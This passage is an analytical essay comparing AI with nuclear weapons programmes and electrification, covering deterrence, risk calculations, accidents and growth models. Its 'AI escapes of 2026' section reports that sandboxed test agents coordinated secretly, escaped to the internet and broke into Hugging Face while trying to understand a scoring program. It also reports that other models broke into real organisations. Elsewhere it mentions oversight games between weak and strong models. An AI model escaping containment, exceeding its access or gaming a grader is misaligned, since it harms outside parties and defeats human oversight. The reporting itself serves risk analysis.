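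AI resembles fission in having a feedback loop. METR's results suggest that better models already help to produce their successors, which better fusion reactors did not do. AI also resembles fission in that spending has steadily produced results people can use. But it resembles fusion in that nobody can say what the finished technology requires, which matters a great deal for the timeline. Frisch and Peierls got the amount of uranium needed for a bomb badly wrong, but they knew what to calculate, and better measurements corrected their figure within a few years. There is no equivalent figure for powerful AI, as the range of seventeen orders of magnitude in Cotra's biological estimates showed.

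On present evidence, fission is the better comparison for research tasks that a computer can grade, where the feedback loop is measurable and getting stronger. Fusion is still a reasonable comparison for the rest of what a scientist or a manager does, and it is consistent with every number in METR's assessment. The seven years from the discovery of fission to the Trinity test therefore show that a known mechanism can lead to a working device very quickly, but they are not a good estimate of how long AI will take.

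## Weapons programmes as a model of severity

Nuclear weapons are also the usual comparison for how much harm AI could do. Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Dario Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Szilard. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian translation of a September 2026 essay in the American journal of that name, gives both examples and argues that the comparison misleads people.

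A nuclear catastrophe could happen because a government decides to use its weapons, because competition pushes rivals to take greater risks, or by accident. The record since 1945 differs for each route, and so does the resemblance to AI.

### Deliberate use

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, killing about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, so estimates of what a large nuclear war would do come from models. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, an effect called nuclear winter. A 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The higher estimate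 is more than 10,000 times the death toll of the 1945 bombings.

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, responds that the present threat is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. On this view, comparing AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. A forecaster who asks only whether AI will kill everyone may overlook slower, less direct ways it could kill a great many people.

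Nuclear war has been avoidable partly because so few people can start one. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, but there are only nine today. In the United States only the president can order a launch. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this authority with that of the heads of the leading AI companies, who decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a president ordering a launch, an executive who releases a model leaves the choice of target to its users. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* article's claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

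The chance that a weapon is used depends heavily on how many people or states hold it. Suppose each holder has a one in a thousand chance of using it in any year, independently of the others. With nine holders, the chance that at least one uses it is about 0.9 percent a year, but with ten thousand it is almost certain. These figures are invented, and someone with a chatbot is much less destructive than a state with missiles. Still, we can't use a history in which a few governments held all the weapons to estimate how often people will misuse an AI that anyone can get.

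### Racing

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Three months later the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons cites both as examples of a framing that leads AI policy astray.

For most of the Manhattan Project, no rival was close behind and finishing second was not the worst possible outcome, although people who use the name for an AI project imply otherwise. By 1942 German officials had decided that they couldn't build a bomb in time to affect the war, and by late 1944 American intelligence officers had found good evidence of this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned of it, but nearly all his colleagues carried on. Einstein had signed the letter to Roosevelt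 because he feared a German bomb, and he later called signing it his biggest regret.

A race can raise the risk of a catastrophe that nobody wants. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who can't bear to lose to a rival might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. If two states each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be 19 percent.

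The United States proposed a way to avoid a nuclear arms race. In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations, adding penalties that no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

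Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that rivals won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants both an agreement with China and a lead over it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would easily spot a desert compound full of chips, that a large fraction of the project's top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait to find out whether the project had succeeded. They instead propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

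Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Both knew this, so neither attacked. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from the claim that a state trying to build superintelligence threatens every other state, because it might succeed and dominate them or lose control of what it built. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop it.

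Rivals also have the means to sabotage a government's AI project, because data centres are fragile and company secrets are easy to steal. A rival could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. A government that expects this has little to gain from pursuing the project.

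Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, but that governments must work to preserve it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement not to bury or fortify data centres. Governments would also put data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and allow inspections to prevent attacks on those that only run chatbots.

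| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid to dominate through superintelligence |
| Threatened response | Destroying the attacker's country | Sabotaging the project |
| Time of the response | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| Warning | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Spies judge how close the project is |
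| What keeps both sides vulnerable | Limits on missile defences | Data centres above ground |

The two schemes differ most in their timing. A nuclear power retaliates against an attack that has already begun, while a government following MAIM must strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's project will become. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this an observability problem.

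Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception, but until someone builds it, no single step in an AI project clearly justifies a missile strike.

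The closest precedents for MAIM are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme had not succeeded by November 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that Bertrand Russell suggested preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built the bomb.

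So states have attacked the programmes of weaker rivals and tolerated those of strong ones. This record is poor support for a threat that the United States and China are supposed to make against each other. Cyberattacks are cheaper than air strikes and easier to deny, so governments might use them more readily. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A company with good backups might recover faster than Iran did.

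Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, doubts that the AI race is stable enough for deterrence. The Cold War superpowers faced the same choice repeatedly, which can make restraint rational. Kluth thinks AI is changing too fast for that and prefers an image from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, but a provocation or a miscalculation could still start a fire. Nuclear deterrence has also lost some of its safeguards, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

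Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because without verification or the threat of force, states would break a treaty to pause AI. They also intend the standoff to last only until rivals can inspect each other's projects, not for decades, which is a more modest aim than the comparison with the Cold War suggests.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Scientists on the Manhattan Project also calculated whether their work could kill everyone. In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to discuss the physics of a bomb. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than the centre of the sun and might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, but Oppenheimer was worried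 enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who oversaw their work.

The answer depended on whether burning air would gain heat from fusion faster than it lost heat as radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and a colleague wrote up the Los Alamos calculation in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They chose pessimistic values where they lacked measurements, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at roughly a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread through the air, and even less likely that it would spread without limit. However, they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

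Hendrycks and colleagues write that Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower. They want AI held to a similar standard. But the evidence for Compton's threshold is thin, coming from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton about a conversation seventeen years earlier. In his 1956 memoir, Compton described the same conversation without giving a number. He wrote that nobody should ever make the bombs unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any chance of such an explosion. The 1946 calculation also gave a safety factor of 1.6 rather than a probability.

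Probably no one ever applied the three-in-a-million limit. It would also have been less strict than it sounds, since with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, before counting future generations. Even so, Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI is more than 30,000 times higher.

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked AI companies to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that it would escape human control. He called this probability the Compton constant and put it above 90 percent. In a paper with three of his students, he had tested how well weaker language models could oversee stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for flaws hidden in computer code. They estimated that oversight of a model 400 points stronger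 than its overseer, on a scale like the one that ranks chess players, would succeed in 52 percent of debates but only 9 to 14 percent of the other games.

Tegmark's request is easier to defend than his estimate. The physicists knew which processes would heat the air and which would cool it, so they could be deliberately pessimistic about each. Nobody knows whether controlling a superintelligence would be more like winning the debate, which gives an estimated risk of about 48 percent, or finding the flaws, which gives about 90 percent. A company's own number would be just as uncertain, but publishing the calculation would let outsiders find its mistakes, as Bethe did with Teller's.

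### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to yield about 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT, but it yielded about 15. Radioactive fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

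The designers had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. About 60 percent of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause more reactions. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than planned, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around it.

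Ord observes in *The Precipice* that the bomb's designers faced two major questions about thermonuclear reactions and got one of them right. Their record shows that a calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation, though it doesn't mean that the atmosphere had an even chance of burning. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg developed this argument about unreliable calculations in a 2010 paper. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and one in a hundred of those mistakes hides a real disaster, the risk is at least one in 100,000, however small a risk the physicists had calculated. That is more than three times Compton's supposed threshold.

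An AI company could likewise measure every danger it knows about and still miss another. For example, researchers who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The amount of lithium in the Bikini bomb limited how far the explosion could exceed predictions, but nobody has worked out a comparable limit for recursive self-improvement.

### Accidents and near-misses

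On 21 May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was showing colleagues at Los Alamos how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality. He lowered a half-shell of beryllium, which reflects neutrons, over the core and used the blade of a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and the people in the room saw a blue flash. Slotin knocked the shell away, but he had already received a dose of radiation that killed him nine days later. The same core had killed Harry Daghlian the year before, after he dropped a brick of neutron-reflecting metal onto it.

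Slotin understood the danger as well as anyone, and he had seen a colleague die of it. After his death, Los Alamos stopped people from doing such experiments by hand and had them work by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away, which protected them because radiation weakens with distance.

Accidents with finished weapons could have been much worse. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. An engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

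The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 produced several near-misses at once. The essay that Minval Politika translated recalls that a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Fighters carrying nuclear weapons went to protect an American spy plane that had accidentally entered Soviet airspace. American officials were also planning an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. According to the essay, this history undermines the usual story that treaties, hotlines and careful deterrence kept the peace. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the same essay, warns in its headline that luck can run out.

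Eighty-one years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of a nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 percent. At 0.1 percent a year it would be 92 percent, and at 3 percent a year, 8 percent. The record makes a risk of several percent a year unlikely, but it hardly helps distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent. The record for advanced AI is much shorter and so even less informative.

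### The AI escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to have no internet access. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They found a way out to the internet, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

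At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest break-in was in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 computer systems. According to the essay that Minval Politika translated, Google and Meta also reported that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The essay adds that none of the companies' incidents had caused large-scale damage.

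The containment still failed each time. At Hugging Face the damage was small largely because the agents were trying to do well on a test, which gave them little reason to harm anyone. Agents with a worse aim could have left the sandbox by the same route. Everyone in the room knows at once when a criticality accident happens, but OpenAI took a week to identify the cause of this attack. The attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

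In War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares these failures with the American military's practice of "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Soldiers guard the weapons, and locks prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as possible. Gibbons wants stricter sandboxes, and thinks protecting the public may also require delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting recursive self-improvement. Containing an AI model is also harder than securing a warhead, because a model can try to escape.

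### Objections to the comparison

Most critics of the nuclear analogy focus on policy, arguing that the institutions that restrained nuclear weapons would not restrain AI. But some of their objections imply that AI could do more harm than the analogy suggests, and others imply that it would do less.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still control them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments produced two. AI executives answer to investors, whereas a president, according to Gibbons, answers to voters, can face impeachment, and depends on officers who may refuse an illegal order.

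AI is also much easier to copy. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient that governments could control as tightly. Advanced chips come closest because a single company in Taiwan makes most of them. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

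A finished model is software, which people can copy and share indefinitely. Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone with an open model can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. They also note that a nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, whereas the same AI system might help one person design a medicine and another make a nerve agent.

These are good reasons to doubt that governments could control AI as they control uranium, but not to expect less harm from it. A dangerous capability that is in private hands and that anyone can copy is worse than one under military guard.

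Horowitz and Kahn argue for expecting less harm because AI is not a weapon. They say it has uses throughout the economy, most of them commercial, while the most important political use of nuclear technology has always been the bomb. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, likewise calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. Horowitz and Kahn also doubted in 2025 that AI would give unskilled people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, and said it was uncertain whether that risk was real or hypothetical.

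If they are right, the average use of AI will be far less harmful than the average use of a nuclear weapon. But the severity of AI risk also depends on the worst uses. Most uses of chemistry are peaceful, for example, but armies have also used it to make poison gas.

Klyman and Piliero also observe that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. They believe, as the *Foreign Affairs* article argues, that Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded governments to control nuclear weapons, and they hope that AI regulation won't need a similar catastrophe. The lack of such a catastrophe is a more basic problem for estimates of severity. After August 1945 it was clear that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but people still disagree about whether AI could do anything comparable. An argument that begins with Hiroshima therefore assumes part of what it needs to prove.

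### Learning from the differences

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, thinks such differences can be useful. She searched academic databases and the web and reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They dealt with the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation. Her main finding is that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI to be much like a nuclear weapon.

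Researchers can adapt theories about weapons programmes to AI. Stafford and colleagues combined models of an arms race and a patent race, and found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Researchers can also use the analogy to learn what would fail. Many of the works Hatz reviewed consider the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for AI, but most of these also stress its limits, because software is harder to track than uranium. Finally, the early proposals for international control make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because American officials once offered to give up their monopoly on the bomb, even though their proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed.

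Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so scholars who found nothing useful in the comparison were unlikely to appear in her review. Researchers can learn from a difference between the nuclear case and AI only if they already understand AI well enough to recognise it. When they conclude that inspectors can't count models as they count warheads, they rely mostly on their knowledge of software.

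Some of the differences are also smaller than critics suggest. Private companies have built and run nuclear power stations for decades, and De La Bruyère and Picarsic (2025) point out that the 1954 US law that opened nuclear technology to commercial use also kept it under federal regulators. Hatz cites a study by Baker, who argues that governments could manage the difficulties of verification if they concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a similar lesson from the history of nuclear inspections and recommends that technical work begin now, even if an agreement seems politically unlikely.

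Despite their objections, Klyman and Piliero think one nuclear precedent is worth copying. They report that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which are code locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Jason Matheny, a former American security official, has called for an AI equivalent, a safety technology that each country would want its competitors to use. Unlike a lock on a single warhead, a lock on an AI model would have to keep working in every copy, including copies whose owners are trying to remove the lock.

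## Electrification and the Industrial Revolution

Most technologies spread through millions of separate decisions by firms and households, unlike the atomic bomb, which governments built in secret and kept control of. People who expect AI to spread through such decisions usually compare it to electricity or the steam engine, but they can reach opposite forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy about as slowly as electric motors changed factories. The economist Robin Hanson points to the Industrial Revolution as a whole, after which the world economy doubled about sixty times faster than it had under farming. He thinks another jump like it could come within a century or so.

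### The dynamo and the factory

Electricity is the standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that most of the economy uses but that needs complementary inventions and reorganisation before it pays off. Its *diffusion*, or spread from invention to ordinary use, took about half a century. Companies opened central power stations in London and New York in the early 1880s. But in 1899, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* by the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

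David wanted to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 might have said the same of dynamos, which generate electric current.

Much of the delay came from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. A History News Network article on David's paper describes how owners stacked the floors around the engine and ran all the belts at the same speed. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The big gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then have a single floor, with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and the buildings could be lighter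 because the ceilings no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest.

Few factory owners hurried to rebuild, because a profitable steam-driven mill was worth keeping until it wore out and engineers had to learn the new designs by trying them. Steam engines still provided about 80 percent of mechanical drive at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983), and electric motors provided about 78 percent by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, credit the new kind of factory with a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War. The acceleration was unusually broad, with productivity growing faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of the 14 major branches of manufacturing. The exception, transport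 equipment, had already had its surge.

David's analogy was a fairly good forecast for computers. American productivity growth roughly doubled around 1995, five years after his paper, and stayed high for about a decade. Computers, like electricity, offer some support for the view that new technologies take a long time to raise productivity, although two cases are a very small sample.

### AI as normal technology

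In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor applied this history to AI. They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. In his 2026 Seoul keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan illustrates these stages with software. First, researchers improve the models. Second, companies turn the models into products, such as agents that write code. Third, programmers learn what those products are good for. Fourth, the industry reorganises around them, perhaps with each business writing its own software instead of buying it. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades and says it has not really started, even among programmers. The equivalent change in factories took about 40 years.

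The forecast doesn't require models to stop improving, because the last stage is the slowest. Many people warmed to the essay in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found this strange and wrote that a breakthrough announced the next day should not count against their view either. This means that most AI news can't test their view, and only evidence about adoption or its effects can. They do name one development, recursive self-improvement, that would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

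The word "normal" in the title of "AI as Normal Technology" has misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually matter as much as the Industrial Revolution and automate most of today's mental work. They expect people to become like crane operators, who control the machine but do none of the lifting.

They also have a more specific reason to expect delay. Suppose an AI agent completes 70 percent of the tasks a company gives it. The company can hand over that 70 percent if the agent always succeeds at the same tasks, but if it fails unpredictably three times in ten at every task, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan reports that the usual tests of agents didn't distinguish between these cases, so his team at Princeton built measures that do. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

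On severity, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly expect harms familiar from other technologies, such as accidents, criminal misuse, job losses, inequality and surveillance. Electricity caused fires and fatal shocks. Within about fifteen years of the first power stations, American insurers were funding a laboratory to test equipment, and a national code set rules for wiring. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means building institutions that can absorb and repair unforeseen harms. They observe that chatbot-induced delusions surprised most experts, while the widespread election manipulation that many had predicted did not occur.

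Their case on safety is weaker than their case on economics, and they say a reader can accept one without the other. They argue that benefits and risks appear when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal OpenAI test. They also wrote that controlling an AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Containment failures at several companies in 2026 are evidence against this, though a defender could reply that the test environments were badly built and the damage was small.

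### The exchange with AI 2027

Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within about a year. People have treated the two documents as opposites ever since. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists.

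Part of that dispute is about how quickly people are adopting AI now. Those who see rapid adoption can cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this includes software that types up dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to counting everyone with access to a product as a user of all it can do. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

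In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI. By this they mean systems that can learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as the best people, which is close to powerful AI. Until then, automating one part of a job will leave people busy with the rest, and firms will hand over work gradually. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived in the next decade, the result would not be normal.

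Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group mostly agree about how far the comparison with electricity reaches, but disagree about whether a laboratory could soon produce strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would take long trial and error in the real world, which would limit the speed of development. The *AI 2027* group thinks that automated research could get there much faster, probably within a decade. Each side can explain why the next few years might look ordinary. Both expected that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, but the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October 2026 already puts that expectation in doubt, at least for mathematics.

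The *AI 2027* side can argue that AI would spread faster than electricity did. Owners had to wait for engineers to work out how to reorganise factories around electric motors, whereas an AI as capable as the best engineers could plan the reorganisation, write the missing software and train the staff itself. New firms could also start without any old machinery to protect, and AI needs no equivalent of the power grid because customers already have the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has made diffusion slightly faster.

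Their main answer is that greater intelligence would not eliminate many delays. Narayanan's example is medicine, where a clinical trial can require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. A superintelligence could choose better drugs to test, but it would still have to wait to learn whether patients lived longer. The argument is strong for cancer treatments but weak for work done entirely on computers, which does not require waiting for patients. It also offers little reassurance about sabotage or theft, since neither needs a regulator's approval.

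### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) modeled two million years of estimated world output as a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times faster than in the period before.

For the earliest period, population must serve as a proxy for output. Our ancestors numbered about ten thousand two million years ago and about four million ten thousand years ago, an average of one doubling every 230,000 years. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* estimated that the industrial economy doubled about every fifteen years, sixty times faster than the farming economy, which therefore took about 900 years to double. The last two rows of the table below apply the two past speed-ups to the industrial doubling time.

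| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 230,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Next mode, if it repeats the smaller speed-up | About 3 months | 60 times |
| Next mode, if it repeats the larger speed-up | About 3 weeks | 250 times |

Hanson's own forecasts have varied more than this. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected the next growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In 2000, he suggested that it would arrive within a century, with a doubling time of days. *Testing My Growth Model* predicts a transition lasting less than five years to an economy that doubles every month or faster. This spread is unsurprising because the extrapolation rests on only two earlier transitions.

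The model also gives a rough date for the end of the industrial mode. If this mode multiplies output 400-fold, as population growth under hunting would suggest, it will last eight or nine doublings of fifteen years each, or about 130 years. In 1998 Hanson said it had lasted about a century, which would put its end around 2030. A start a few decades later or a longer doubling time would move the end towards the middle of this century.

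Hanson's list of growth modes includes no mechanism to explain why there should be a fourth. Farming and factories raised growth for different reasons. Hanson has argued elsewhere that the most likely cause of a fourth mode is machines that can do human work. If so, the forecast depends on how soon people can build such machines, which we can't learn from the history of farming.

### More output, more people, more ideas

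A rival account replaces the separate modes with a single feedback loop. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. For most of history, a better plough or crop meant that more children survived, and some of them thought of further improvements.

David Roodman, who modelled this history for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk, writes the loop roughly as

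g = s × y^B

where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy, s is a constant and B is the strength of the feedback. If B is zero, the economy grows at the same percentage rate however large it gets. If B is one, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. Starting from 3 percent growth, the economy would double in 19 years, then in 13, then in 9. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to just 61 years. Output can't become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point, but it could describe an enormous acceleration first. Any B above zero implies infinite output in a finite time, and a larger B implies it sooner.

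The equation has already failed once. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists how long world output took to double since the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the current one is slower still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend.

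Tom Davidson offered an explanation in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* From the late nineteenth century, people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extra output no longer produced extra people, which broke the loop. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more chips and run more AI workers on them, without the twenty years it takes to raise a human worker. If those AI workers could do nearly everything that people do, including research, B would rise above zero again. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, a rate at which the world economy would double in under three years. He thought it plausible that this would happen by 2100.

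The phrase "nearly everything" matters because the kind of bottleneck that can hold back AI research could also hold back the whole economy. If people still had to do a tenth of the work in every product, making the rest instant would produce a one-time tenfold increase in output. Davidson's argument works only if the share of work that people have to do keeps shrinking.

### How good are the ancient data?

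In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer found that population growth rose in proportion to population over most of human history. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book from decades earlier in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He concluded that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. The rise could equally have been a one-off change, as societies that lived on crops and muscle power became societies with factories, science and coal.

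The distinction matters for AI. If growth had been speeding up for ten thousand years before it slowed in 1975, we would have some reason to expect the acceleration to return. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, there is no long-run acceleration to resume.

Christiano replied to Garfinkel that population growth must have sped up. If the world's population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have increased it 13,000-fold, far more than anyone thinks it grew. But he admitted that the argument is fragile. If the population in the year 0 was larger than historians think, and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is believable without any acceleration. Christiano agreed that the data from before 1500 are too noisy to settle much, and relied more on the clear acceleration afterwards.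 Garfinkel thought even that later period was unusual, because potatoes and maize from the Americas had fed a surge in population elsewhere.

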